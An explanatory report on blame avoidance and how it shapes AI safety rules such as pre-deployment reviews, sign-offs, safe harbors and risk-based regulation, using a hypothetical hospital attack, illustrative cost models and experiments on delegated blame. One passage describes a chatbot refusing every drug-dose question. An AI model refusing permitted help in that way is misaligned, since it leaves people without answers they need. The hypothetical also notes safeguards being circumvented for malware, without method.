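# Blame Avoidance and the Design of AI Safety Rules

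## What blame avoidance means and which AI safety rules are in question

In political science, blame avoidance means acting or designing rules to reduce the blame one would receive if harm occurred. Kent Weaver introduced the idea to modern political science in 1986 with work on politicians, and Christopher Hood later applied it to organisations and their procedures. The idea is relevant to safety rules because they set in advance who must examine a product, who must vouch for it and who pays when it injures someone. Legislators are now writing such rules for frontier models, the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. California and New York both did so in 2025, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, describe the two laws as the beginnings of a de facto American standard for catastrophic AI risks.

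In a hypothetical case, a company spends three weeks testing a new AI model. Its staff find that a persistent user can get the model to produce working malware about once in two hundred attempts. The head of safety signs a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. A government institute then examines the model for two weeks, finds another way around the safeguards and tells the company. The company fixes part of the problem and puts the model on sale. Four months later, a criminal gang uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and two patients die.

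Most people would blame the gang first. Whom they blame next depends on arrangements made long before the deaths. If the institute could only advise, the company alone chose to release the model, and the institute can point to its warning. If the law required the institute's approval, the company can point to that approval, and a minister has to explain to parliament why officials let the model through. The signed statement gives reporters a named person to pursue, or a different firm if an outside auditor signed it. If a statute protects any developer that published a safety plan and kept to it, the company may owe the families nothing in court while newspapers go on blaming it. The example keeps the model, the gang and the deaths the same in every version. In practice, a different arrangement might have stopped the release or got the flaw fixed, but nobody can determine that by finding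 out who was blamed.

### Blame, liability and cause

Political scientists conventionally define blame as perceived avoidable harm combined with perceived responsibility, as Hood, Jennings and Copeland do in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*. Because both parts are perceptions, someone under attack can try to change either one. The company might argue that the gang would have found another tool, so its release made no difference to the patients, or it might concede the harm and say that the decision was really the institute's. Hinterleitner (2020), in *Blame Games in the Political Sphere*, describes how opponents emphasize the loss and tie it to whoever holds office. Philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts beliefs, emotions and sanctions among the responses that blaming can involve, some of them entirely private. Public blame matters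 most for the design of rules because it is the kind that makes people lose elections, jobs and customers.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating causal responsibility from role duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. Under the test it adopts, an actor causes an event if what the actor did was a necessary element of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the event. The hospital deaths have many causes under this test: the attack, the release, the half-finished repair and perhaps the hospital's failure to keep backups.

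Legal liability requires more than that. To win a negligence claim, the families would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the deaths, and that deaths of this kind fell within the duty's scope. If the company tested as carefully as a reasonable developer would, it could be a cause of the deaths and owe nothing. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that the law can also hold a party vicariously responsible without any causal contribution from that party, usually an employer who pays for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are compatible if the necessary cause may be the employee's act and someone else may have to pay.

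Public blame does not exactly match causation or liability. In *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) propose that a person first notices that an event has broken a norm, then asks whether an agent caused it, and only then asks whether the agent meant it. They accept that people can skip steps and reason towards conclusions they already favour. In *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010), only ratings of each actor's causal impact predicted blame, although theories of blame usually hold that observers also consider whether the actor could have controlled or foreseen the outcome. Participants blamed an innocent actor less in view of what the negligent actor had caused, but did not blame the negligent actor less in view of what the innocent actor had caused. The study covers a single case of negligence, but if this result held generally, a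 careless developer would gain little by pointing to a careful reviewer's part in the harm.

In this report, blame avoidance means trying to escape blame, while blame shifting means the movement of blame from one party to another, whether or not anyone intended it. Hood and colleagues think it vital to separate trying to avoid blame from succeeding, since the literature uses one phrase for both.

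### Reviews, sign-offs and safe harbors

A pre-deployment review is an examination of an AI model, by its developer or an outsider, before release. The most important feature of an outside review is whether the reviewer can block the release. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), launched in November 2023 and since renamed the AI Security Institute, does not have that power. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the institute does not intend its evaluations to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe", and it leaves the decision to release with the developers. An American executive order of June 2026 likewise asks developers for early access but does not require it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. However, a commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, suggests that joining the American scheme may prove close to mandatory, because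 a developer that stays out risks its reputation and invites national security scrutiny.

*Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. It is modelled on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft types. Under the paper's proposal for AI, a developer would need authorisation before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The developer would then run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. Only a model that met every requirement could go on sale, with conditions attached. In the hospital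 case, such a regulator would have had to decide whether one success in two hundred attempts was tolerable, and would have been responsible for that decision.

A sign-off is a named person's or body's formal statement that a product or decision meets a standard. When a company officer signs, the statement ties a corporate decision to one person, who may then examine the evidence more carefully or may just want more documentation. When an auditor signs, an outside firm puts its name to the statement. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, leaves open whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits. It quotes an objection from The Future Society, a nonprofit, that making auditors bear all the liability presupposes an ability to audit for novel risks. The Future Society also warned of "liability-washing",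 its term for commissioning an external audit with the ulterior aim of evading liability.

A human overseer signs off on smaller things more often, usually single outputs of a system already in use. For example, a doctor may accept or reject a diagnostic program's recommendation. Porter and colleagues describe the worry that this person becomes a "liability sink", the easiest party to sue, or a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for failures in a system that other people built. An overseer with too little time to intervene, or too little information to disagree, can still be the last person involved before the harm occurs.

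A safe harbor protects a party from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions, and its effect depends mostly on what those conditions are. A developer might qualify by producing documents, such as a published safety plan, which it could do without changing the model at all. It might instead have to run specified tests and fix the problems they reveal. That ties protection more closely to safety, but somebody then has to judge whether the fixes were good enough. Or it might qualify by reporting, so that a company that promptly disclosed the hospital attack would escape a fine and other developers would learn of the weakness. A safe harbor could also cover researchers. NTIA records that a number of commenters wanted one for researchers who test AI systems in good faith, while some doubted whether AI companies should have one for harms their systems cause.

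### Risk-based regulation and two kinds of error

Risk-based regulation matches legal duties and regulators' attention to the estimated size of each risk. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires producers of high-risk systems to carry out assessments before deployment, and *Certified Safe* proposes covering only models trained with more than some large amount of computation. Regulators have few inspectors, and time spent on trivial products leaves less for dangerous ones. Some harm will therefore come from products the regulator deliberately left alone. "Risk" here can mean societal risk, which is the risk of harm to the public that the rule is meant to reduce, or institutional risk, which is the risk to an organisation's own standing, budget or legal position. If the model in the hospital case had fallen just below the threshold for review, the institute would have been following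 a sensible plan and would still have faced bad press.

False approval means allowing the release of a product that turns out to do more harm than good. *Certified Safe* describes a case from 1937, when the American firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide. The company's control laboratory had cleared it after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than a hundred people died. No law then required a regulator's consent, so the false approval was the company's own. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The two deaths in the hospital case do not by themselves make the release a false approval, since the model may have prevented more harm than it caused, but they would attract blame either way.

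False refusal, which means blocking or delaying a product that would have done more good than harm, is much harder to see. Frances Kelsey of the FDA turned down the application for thalidomide and was proved right when the drug was found to cause birth defects, most of them outside the United States. If the drug had been harmless, her refusal would have deprived patients of a useful medicine, and hardly any of them would have known whom to blame. Likewise, a regulator that blocked the model in the hospital case might have kept another hospital from using it to find weaknesses in its own defences. Curl and Rozenshtein note that preventive rules require someone to predict harms and so risk being overbroad, especially for a technology with so many uses. Waiting until harm occurs also hurts people, first of all the victims, who are injured and then have to seek compensation through slow and uncertain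 proceedings.

### Three separate questions

A review, a sign-off or a safe harbor may move blame, and it may reduce harm. Its drafters may also have chosen it in order to move blame. These three claims need different evidence. Surveys, experiments and press coverage are evidence of where blame goes. Showing that a rule reduces harm requires comparing outcomes with and without it. Showing motive requires evidence of what the drafters wanted, which they seldom write down.

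The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving test car killed in Arizona in 2018, shows that knowing who took the blame doesn't establish whether a safeguard works or why a company adopted it. Porter and colleagues accept that the car's safety driver was negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. Having a human overseer therefore concentrated legal responsibility on the driver. Her presence did not save Herzberg, though one crash cannot show how many others safety drivers have prevented. Uber's motive is also unclear from the case, because a company would put a person in that seat whether it wanted someone to brake or someone to blame.

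A rule can also shift blame and reduce harm at the same time. Once American law required new drugs to have FDA approval, the agency became answerable for the drugs it let through, as it had not been for Massengill's elixir. The power to withhold approval also let Kelsey keep thalidomide off the American market. The members of Congress who voted for the 1938 law may have wanted to protect patients, to show voters they had acted after a hundred deaths, or both. The timing of the vote fits any of these motives.

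Harm can decrease while blame stays where it was. If an advisory institute finds a flaw and the developer repairs it, the model is safer, but the developer still decides whether to release it. People who are plainly trying to escape blame also often fail. Hood and colleagues examined 106 responses by four heads of government to scandals over their personal conduct, using hostile press coverage to measure blame. The leaders' interventions systematically affected the next day's coverage only when they were personal statements. Those scandals were about money and sex, which are far removed from product safety, but they show that an intention to avoid blame is poor evidence that anyone avoided it. It is also poor evidence about harm. A developer that commissions an audit purely to have something to show a court may still learn of real flaws and fix them.

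## Theories and models of how fear of blame shapes rules

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions and care less about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributes this to a negativity bias among voters, who react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. As a hypothetical example, suppose a policy gives sixty voters a gain of 10 each and forty others a loss of 10 each, for a net gain of 200. If everyone feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain, the politician who passes the policy earns 600 units of gratitude and 800 of resentment. A politician who wants to win the next election will drop the policy even though it does more good than harm.

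The strategies that Weaver derives from this include limiting the agenda, passing the buck, finding a scapegoat and jumping on the bandwagon. In AI policy, a committee chair limits the agenda by keeping a liability bill from reaching a vote, and passes the buck by leaving an agency to decide which models are too dangerous. After the hospital attack, a minister might make a scapegoat of the head of safety who signed the release statement. A legislator might jump on the bandwagon by voting for a popular AI bill despite private doubts.

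Weaver also expects politicians to give up discretion, even when keeping it would let them claim credit. This is the part of the theory most relevant to writing rules. For example, a statute might send every model above a fixed amount of computation to review and give the minister no say in the result. The minister couldn't take credit for a good release or speed up the review of a useful model, but nobody could ask why the minister let a bad one through. An ambitious minister would have little reason to accept this trade unless voters weighed losses more heavily than gains. In Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, Weaver later added that politics dominated by negative messages tends to end in stalemate, so fear of blame may also prevent any AI rule from being adopted.

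Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance from reactive blame avoidance and model them as consecutive decisions. Writing a rule is anticipatory and affects which excuses are available once people are angry, so evidence about excuses may be a poor guide to rules. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. This counts against a crude version of Weaver's theory in which avoiding blame always works, but it is weaker evidence about politicians who arranged years earlier never to have to make the decision.

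### Delegating the decision

*Legislative choice of regulatory forms* (Fiorina, 1982) asks when and why the US Congress sets up a regulatory agency rather than writing a law for the courts to enforce. Legislators face the same choice over AI. They could prohibit the release of any model that produces working malware on request, and leave prosecutors and judges to apply the ban. They would then be answerable for the ban's wording, including every useful model it kept off the market. If they instead told an agency to prevent "unreasonable" risks, the agency would have to decide which risks were unreasonable, and angry developers and victims would complain to the agency first.

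Avoiding the political costs of regulating directly is only one of the explanations Fiorina surveyed for why legislators delegate to agencies. Legislators might also believe that agencies do the job better, hold an ideology that favours delegation, or feel unsure how the regulatory process will turn out. Fiorina considered most of these explanations compatible with one another and drew no firm conclusion. But he thought the familiar claim that modern problems are too complex and legislators too busy was largely a rationalization, because politicians who have the incentive manage to deal with complexity and find the time.

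This objection is weaker for AI than for areas such as tax law. The tests that reveal a model's dangerous abilities may change several times between a bill's introduction and its first enforcement, and amending a statute is slow, so even a legislator with no fear of blame would have good reason to let experts choose the tests. But testing can't determine how much risk the public should bear. If a legislature also delegates that decision, blame avoidance becomes a more plausible part of the explanation.

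Delegation protects legislators only if voters don't blame them for delegating. In *Delegation and accountability*, Fox and Jordan model a politician who can either set policy directly or hand it to an expert bureaucrat, and who considers how that choice affects both policy and elections. They identify conditions under which delegation gives the politician some plausible deniability. The denial can be plausible because a politician who cared only about good policy would often hand a technical decision to an expert too, so voters can't be sure which kind of politician they have. Anyone who tries to infer motive from the text of an AI statute faces the same difficulty.

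### Hood's three families of strategy

In *The Blame Game*, Hood sorted blame avoidance in public organisations into three types. Presentational strategies aim to reduce public recognition of mistakes, according to the Times Higher Education review of the book. Agency strategies shift responsibility to someone else. Policy strategies change what an organisation does or the routines it follows.

In the hospital case, the company would be using a presentational strategy if it described the gang as unusually skilled and published the number of attacks its safeguards had stopped. Neither statement would change the model. Earlier, the company might use an agency strategy by hiring an outside auditor to sign the release statement, or the government might use one by giving the decision to an independent institute. This could reduce harm if the new decision-maker were better informed or more careful.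 As a policy strategy, the company might remove a feature, or the institute might adopt a fixed list of tests and consider nothing else. Policy strategies often affect harm and sometimes increase it. If a company's chatbot declines every question about drug doses, the company will never have to explain a wrong answer, but a parent who needs a correct answer at midnight won't get one.

Hood liked classifications but knew their limits. Page and McLean (2025) recall in *Christopher Hood*, a memoir for the British Academy, that he asked whether displaying the government tools in his earlier scheme was any more useful than collecting stamps. The same question applies to the three families. They help an investigator decide where to look, but nearly every safety rule fits one of them, whatever its drafters wanted. Hood also did not explain everything by blame. According to a review from the LSE,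 he accepted that politicians and senior managers also claim credit, but held that blame avoidance often dominates an organisation's standard routines.

### Risk scores as a defence

Risk-based regulation can serve as a policy strategy in Hood's sense. *The Government of Risk* (2001), by Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, compared British regimes for different hazards and treated blame avoidance as one of the forces that shape them. Under risk-based regulation, a regulator publishes a method for scoring products by risk and inspects those with high scores. If a product with a low score then injures someone, the regulator can reply that nobody can inspect everything and that its staff followed the published method. Critics must then show that the method was unreasonable, which is a duller and more technical complaint than asking why officials let a dangerous product through.

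The accounting scholar Michael Power warned in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that professionals were increasingly managing risks to their own reputations at the expense of their judgement. Rothstein, Michael Huber and George Gaskell (2006) based a theory on the difference between societal and institutional risk. They describe a spiral in which an organisation that takes on a societal risk acquires an institutional one, because it can now fail at the task. If it responds with more procedures, it creates more things to fail at. Before a government sets up an AI institute, no official has to answer for a missed flaw in a model. Afterwards, the institute's managers do, so they may require staff to document every test in a set form. An inquiry into a later accident can then check whether staff completed the forms. Filling them in takes time from testing, although a good record may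 help the next team notice what nobody tried.

A published risk score can also expose a regulator to blame. Officials who announce that they will tolerate one serious failure in ten thousand uses admit that they expect some failures, and a victim's lawyer will quote the figure. A regulator that cared only about avoiding blame might prefer vague language about "appropriate" safety. Whether numbers protect officials therefore depends on whether the public accepts that some risk is unavoidable.

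Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), argues that American and European lawmakers have converged on risk regulation for AI and taken on its "policy baggage". Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt the technology, so its tools are designed to fix a system rather than to decide whether anyone should use it. It works best on harms that are easy to count. It can also make policy decisions look like technical ones. In the hospital case, testers could measure how often the attack succeeded, but not whether that rate was tolerable. If a standard classifies the rate as "medium" and permits medium risks, it is hard to tell who decided to tolerate it.

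Two further items in Kaminski's list concern what happens after an accident. Risk regulation typically doesn't compensate injured people, so the company could fully comply with a risk-assessment law and the patients' families would still receive nothing under it. The lighter forms of risk regulation now common for AI also lack the feedback that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, provides. A lawsuit can force a company to explain how an accident happened, and the verdict can change what other companies do. A completed risk assessment has no such effect unless the law requires someone to reopen it. Kaminski adds that the regulated industry can capture efforts to make risk regulation more responsive.

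Kaminski distinguishes at least four models of risk regulation, which would place blame differently. The heavily quantitative model that developed in American administrative law between the 1960s and the 1980s gives an agency a figure to cite in its defence. The US National Environmental Policy Act uses risk assessment for democratic oversight, which makes an agency's choices easier to criticise. A British model allocates regulators' capacity and enforcement according to risk, which helps regulators defend their decisions to leave some products alone. Enterprise risk management, exemplified by the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the company manage its own risks, so the company can later produce records of having done so. Kaminski doesn't allege that lawmakers chose any of these models to escape blame. She writes that they take a normative stance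 on AI "knowingly or not", and a rule can likewise shift blame without anyone having planned it.

### When fear of blame does good

Hood thinks blaming can do some good because it can help to establish who is responsible, and he examines positive as well as negative kinds of blame avoidance. A company that expects hard questions after an accident has reason to decide in advance who may halt a release, to keep its test results and to bring in a second team when the first is unsure. A head of safety who fears being named in the newspapers may refuse to sign off until engineers finish the repair. In the bad cases in Hood's book, nobody can trace who was accountable, or an organisation's procedures seem to ensure that nobody is responsible for anything. People who fear blame will take the easiest way to escape it, whether that is preventing the harm or writing a disclaimer.

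The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a rival account in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of drug regulation at the FDA. He argues that an agency seeks a reputation for doing something valuable that others can't do as well. Its audiences include legislators, scientists, companies and the public, and a good reputation among them brings it autonomy and power. Such an agency tries to avoid blame, but it may also seek responsibility that a pure blame avoider would refuse. The two theories therefore predict different responses if a government offered an AI institute the power to block releases. A blame avoider would prefer to keep giving advice, while a reputation seeker might ask for the power and publicize the first dangerous model it blocked. Many of their other predictions are the same. Under both, an embarrassing false approval damages an agency, so both are consistent with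 slow drug approvals.

### A regulator that feels one error more than the other

The numbers in the following model are illustrative and don't come from any real AI system. A regulator must decide whether to permit a release. With probability p the release causes harm of 900, and otherwise it brings a benefit of 100. Refusal brings neither. Society gains from the release if 100 × (1 − p) is greater than 900 × p, which is true when p is below 0.10.

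Now suppose the regulator feels all the blame for harm but only a tenth of the blame for a lost benefit, because the people who would have benefited never find out. The regulator compares 10 × (1 − p) with 900 × p and stops approving when p reaches 10/910, or about 0.011. It will refuse a model with a 5 percent chance of causing harm, although releasing that model is worth 95 − 45 = 50 to society. If a hundred models had risks spread evenly between zero and 20 percent, releasing about fifty of them would benefit society, but the regulator would approve five or six.

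The same formula also shows how a regulator can be far too lenient. In general, if w is the weight a regulator puts on lost benefits relative to harm, its cutoff is 100w/(100w + 900). A regulator that hears constantly from developers about delay, and can leave others to answer for accidents, might have a w of 10, which gives a cutoff of about 0.53. It would approve a model with a 30 percent chance of harm, at an expected loss to society of 200. Fear of blame therefore makes regulators avoid whichever mistake draws louder criticism, so it can make them too lenient as well as too cautious.

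Even excessive caution can reduce harm at a reasonable cost if developers can respond by making their models safer. Suppose the developer of the model with a 5 percent risk could cut the risk to 1 percent by spending 5 on further tests and repairs. The cautious regulator would then approve it, and society would gain 99 − 9 − 5 = 85, compared with 50 from an immediate release. A regulator with society's cutoff of 0.10 would have approved the riskier version, and a developer that was not liable for accidents would have had no reason to improve it. But if the best repair cut the risk only to 2 percent, the cautious regulator would still refuse, and society would lose a release worth about 80 before the cost of the tests. An assessment of a strict regulator should therefore consider how many developers came back with safer models as well as how many releases it refused.

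### Leaver on regulators who avoid complaints

Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, offers a fuller theory and data. In her model, a public-spirited regulator wants to make good decisions but also wants peers and future employers to think she is able. She should be tough on a company if its costs are low and generous if they are high, but she does not know for certain which is true. More able regulators get more accurate information. The company knows its own costs and publicises only the mistakes that hurt it. It complains loudly if the regulator cuts its prices when its costs have risen, but says nothing if she is too generous.

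Able regulators don't much mind this threat, since a tough decision gives them a chance to show that they were right. Less able regulators have reason to be generous, since nobody will examine a generous decision. But if they were always generous, observers would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and less able regulators would want to make some. In equilibrium, they sometimes follow their information and sometimes favor the company regardless of it. Society gets too many generous decisions, and the bias grows as regulators care more about their reputation relative to public service.

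Leaver tests this against the older theory of capture, in which companies in effect buy their regulators. The two theories make opposite predictions about the length of a regulator's term. In Leaver's model, a regulator with a longer term has more years in office to enjoy having decided well, so her later career matters less by comparison. The weight on reputation is 1/[(1 + i)^(T+1) − 1], where T is the length of the term in years and i is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the weight falls from about 2.9 for a five-year term to 2.5 for a six-year term. Longer terms should therefore make regulators tougher. Under the capture theory, longer terms should make them softer, because a company and a regulator who deal with each other for years come to trust each other and can make corrupt bargains more easily.

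Leaver tests the complaint-avoidance theory on the American state commissions that set electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, its commission can open a formal rate review to bring prices down, or do nothing and hear no complaint. The working-paper version follows 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Having commissioners serve six-year rather than five-year terms was associated with a probability of review about 6 percentage points higher in a given year. The increase was about 12 points where operating expenses were lowest and zero where they were highest, as the theory predicts. An extra year of term was also associated with household bills roughly $20 a year lower. Capture theory requires longer terms to make reviews less likely, but Leaver never finds that effect.

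The raw figures show the same pattern, though less firmly. In five states that changed their commissioners' terms, mostly by shortening them, the share of utilities under a new review fell from 64 percent in 1982 to 5 percent in 1990. In 24 states that kept long terms, it fell from 57 percent to 25 percent. The difference between the two declines, 26 percentage points, is significant only at the 10 percent level. The yearbooks Leaver used also don't consistently record whether the company or the commission asked for the review. This matters because the theory concerns the commission's choice, so she had to control for factors likely to make companies file. Her regressions also allow for the possibility that the states with longer terms differed in other ways.

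Setting electricity prices is very different from judging whether a model can help criminals, but the lesson about who can complain is useful for AI. Unlike the public, a developer with a blocked model knows exactly what it has lost and can afford a press office. The victims of a false approval may be scattered, or may not know that an AI model contributed to their loss. In that case, reviewers would err towards approving models, contrary to the usual account of cautious regulators. A disaster with visible victims, such as the hospital deaths, would push them towards blocking models. Leaver recommends longer terms for regulators and fewer appointments of mid-career professionals who depend on their peers' good opinion. The longer terms go against the common advice to use short contracts to protect against capture.

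### What a safe harbor gives a developer reason to do

A second illustrative model concerns the developer. An accident would cost its victims 1,000. Without special care, it has a 10 percent chance of happening, so the expected harm is 100. Care costs the developer 30 and cuts the chance to 4 percent, so the expected harm falls to 40. Society should want the developer to take care, because the total expected cost is then 30 + 40 = 70 instead of 100.

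Under full liability, the developer pays for every accident it causes, so its costs match society's and it takes care. A safe harbor that protects any developer that completes paperwork costing 5 removes this incentive. The developer then owes nothing for accidents whether it spends 5 on paperwork alone or 35 on paperwork and care, so it does only the paperwork. The chance of an accident stays at 10 percent, and the victims bear the whole loss. If the safe harbor instead requires care, the developer spends 30 on care to gain protection, and the chance of an accident falls to 4 percent. This is as safe as full liability, but the victims of the remaining accidents go uncompensated.

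Full liability is the only rule so far that both induces care and pays the victims, but it depends on the developer being able to pay. Suppose the developer can pay at most 400 in claims before it goes bankrupt. Without care, it expects to pay 10 percent of 400, or 40. With care, it expects to pay 30 for care plus 4 percent of 400, or 46. Liability alone therefore no longer induces care. The conditional safe harbor still does, because a developer that takes care pays only the 30, which is less than 40.

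| Rule | Developer's funds for claims | Does it take care? | Developer's expected cost | Victims' expected unpaid loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 1,000 or more | Yes | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Safe harbor for paperwork | 1,000 or more | No | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| Safe harbor for care | 1,000 or more | Yes | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Full liability | 400 | No | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Safe harbor for paperwork | 400 | No | 5 | 100 | 105 |
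| Safe harbor for care | 400 | Yes | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The poorer developer's victims do better under the conditional safe harbor, even though it takes away their right to sue. Their expected unpaid loss is 40, compared with 60 when they can sue a company that goes bankrupt. The safe harbor makes people safer than liability alone only when the developer has between 300 and 500 to lose. It induces care from 300 upwards, because protection is then worth at least 10 percent of 300, which is 30. Liability alone induces care only from 500 upwards, because care then saves the developer at least 6 percent of 500, which is also 30. Above 500, the safe harbor adds no safety and takes away the victims' compensation. Below 300, neither rule induces care, and a legislator would have to consider something else, such as a reviewer with the power to refuse.

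A negligence rule would lead developers to take care over the same range, because a careful developer owes nothing under it either. Under negligence, a court decides afterwards what counted as reasonable, whereas a safe harbor states the conditions in advance. This gives developers certainty, but the conditions may go out of date. Compulsory insurance could also solve the problem of limited funds. If insurers could observe care, they would charge careful developers about 40 and careless ones about 100, and victims would receive payment either way. However, insurers might not be able to price a kind of accident that has never occurred.

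The model assumes that someone can tell real care from a show of it. Suppose the developer with 400 can spend 5 on a convincing imitation, but loses its protection if inspectors detect the imitation. The expected cost of imitation is then 5 plus 40 times the chance of detection, which is cheaper than real care if inspectors miss the imitation more than three times in eight. A developer with ample funds stands to lose 100 rather than 40, so for it imitation is cheaper only if inspectors miss it more than three times in four. A safe harbor for small developers therefore needs better inspectors than one for large developers, although small companies are the most likely to ask for lighter inspection.

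Public blame can also give a developer reason to take care, because a safe harbor doesn't stop customers from leaving after an accident. Care costs 30 and lowers the chance of an accident by 6 percentage points, so even under the paperwork rule it covers its cost if an accident would lose the developer 500 or more in business. A well-known developer may behave well under a bad safe harbor for this reason, and its conduct would then be poor evidence that the safe harbor works.

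### Telling blame shifting from harm reduction

One way to apply these models to a real rule is to ask whether a developer could qualify for the rule's protection without changing its AI model, its safeguards or its decision to release. If so, the rule may still shift blame and legal costs, but any reduction in harm must come from something else. The answer can differ between developers under the same rule. For example, a requirement to run certain tests changes a good deal at a company that doesn't run them, but nothing at one that already does.

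Liability rules also determine who bears the loss when an accident happens despite precautions. In the table, a well-funded developer takes the same care under full liability as under the conditional safe harbor, and the chance of an accident is 4 percent in both cases. The two rules differ in who pays the remaining 40. Accident rates alone would not reveal this difference, and anyone who looked only at lawsuits could mistake fewer claims for less harm.

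The effect of a review or an outside sign-off depends on whether the reviewer can refuse approval and whether it is held responsible for the result. A reviewer that can refuse and is held responsible for accidents has reason to search hard, and perhaps to refuse too much. If it can refuse but is not held responsible, developers depend on its goodwill or its whims. A reviewer that only advises, and that nobody blames afterwards, still lets a developer say that outsiders examined the model. The reviewer is worst off when it is blamed for releases it could not stop. Its staff would then have good reason to hedge every finding, which would make the findings less useful to the developer.

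The last test, whether measured harm falls, is the most important and the hardest to run. Serious AI accidents may be too rare to compare, and a rule that requires reporting will raise the number of known incidents even if the true number falls. A substitute is to measure the model itself, such as how often attacks on it succeed. If attacks succeeded once in 200 attempts before a review and once in 2,000 after it, the review probably made the model safer. Evaluators would still need to ask whether the developer would have made the repair anyway and whether criminals moved to another model.

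### Other explanations of the same rules

None of these tests can establish why anyone wrote the rule, because the features that fit blame avoidance also fit other motives, most plainly a wish to protect the public. *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* (Black and Murray, 2019) shows that whether governments license a technology before sale has depended largely on the technology itself. Governments regulated radio, which needed scarce spectrum, within about a decade of Marconi's demonstration in 1896, while the telephone, which did not need it, went without comparable American regulation from the 1870s until 1910. Since the deregulation of the 1980s, regulators have tended to step in before a product reaches the market only where public safety or security is at stake, as with medicines and medical devices. A pre-deployment review of AI models that might help criminals or terrorists would fit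 that pattern even if no official feared blame.

Lobbying is a strong alternative to blame avoidance as an explanation for safe harbors in particular. In the model, a well-funded developer saves 65 by moving from full liability to the paperwork rule, so it has a strong reason to ask for the change and help draft it. A legislator who wanted to look active without taking responsibility for strict standards might accept the same text. The two explanations lead to different predictions where the interests of developers and politicians conflict. Developers that face liability would usually like a government body to approve their models, since they could cite the approval in court, but a minister afraid of blame would want that body only to give advice.

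Ideology can lead to rules similar to those produced by fear of blame. A legislator who believes that markets correct their own mistakes will favour voluntary reviews and light duties, regardless of who might be blamed later. If ideology is the cause, the legislator should vote similarly on other industries, whereas the effects of fear of blame should vary with how closely the public is watching. Legislators may also require a safety plan rather than a safety level because nobody yet knows what level a model has reached or how to measure it. That explanation becomes less convincing if good measurements become available and the law still requires only plans.

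International competition may also lead a government to choose advisory reviews and generous safe harbors, if it expects strict rules to drive developers abroad. Black and Murray describe something like this in the early regulation of the internet, when no Western government wanted to be seen as the first to regulate such a creative space. Their account shows that the motives are hard to separate, because a minister who worries about losing an industry may be worrying about the country's income or about who will be blamed for the loss.

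## Experiments on who is blamed when a decision is delegated

In Weaver's and Fiorina's theories, politicians delegate decisions because they expect to pass on the blame as well. Experimenters can test that expectation by comparing cases in which the harm is the same but a different person chose it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) did this in *Shifting the Blame*, using a game that students in Zurich played for money.

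Each group has four players. One, the decider, splits 20 points. A fair split gives everyone 5, while an unfair one gives 9 each to the decider and a second player, the deputy, and 1 each to two receivers. The decider can also hand the choice to the deputy, who can't decline. Afterwards, one receiver, picked at random, can give up a point to remove up to seven points from the other players. Each point is worth three Swiss francs, so punishing costs real money, and the researchers treat the deductions as a measure of whom receivers hold responsible.

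When the split was fair, receivers punished hardly anyone. When it was unfair, they mostly punished whoever had chosen it.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the decider | Average points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The decider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decider delegated and the deputy chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decider could only be fair or delegate, and the deputy chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
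| The decider left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Even delegating to a die gave deciders some protection, although nobody else was available to blame. Receivers took 4.64 points from deciders who were unfair themselves, but 2.98 from those who had let the die decide.

Deciders seem to have understood this. When receivers could punish, 56 percent of deciders delegated, compared with 17 percent when receivers could not. In a ten-round version, the share rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five. The game removes the usual reasons for delegating, such as expertise or lack of time, so this is good evidence that people will hand over a decision to escape punishment. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, who do have those other reasons and whose decisions involve more than a few francs.

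The share of groups that ended up with the unfair split is a rough measure of harm. With punishment possible, it was 38 percent when the decider couldn't delegate and 39 percent when the decider could. Delegation moved the punishment but left the receivers about as well off. One likely reason is that the deputies feared punishment. About three in five of them chose the fair split, whereas without punishment nearly all of the few deputies who got the choice were unfair. Each version had only 32 to 36 groups, so a moderate effect on harm could have gone unnoticed.

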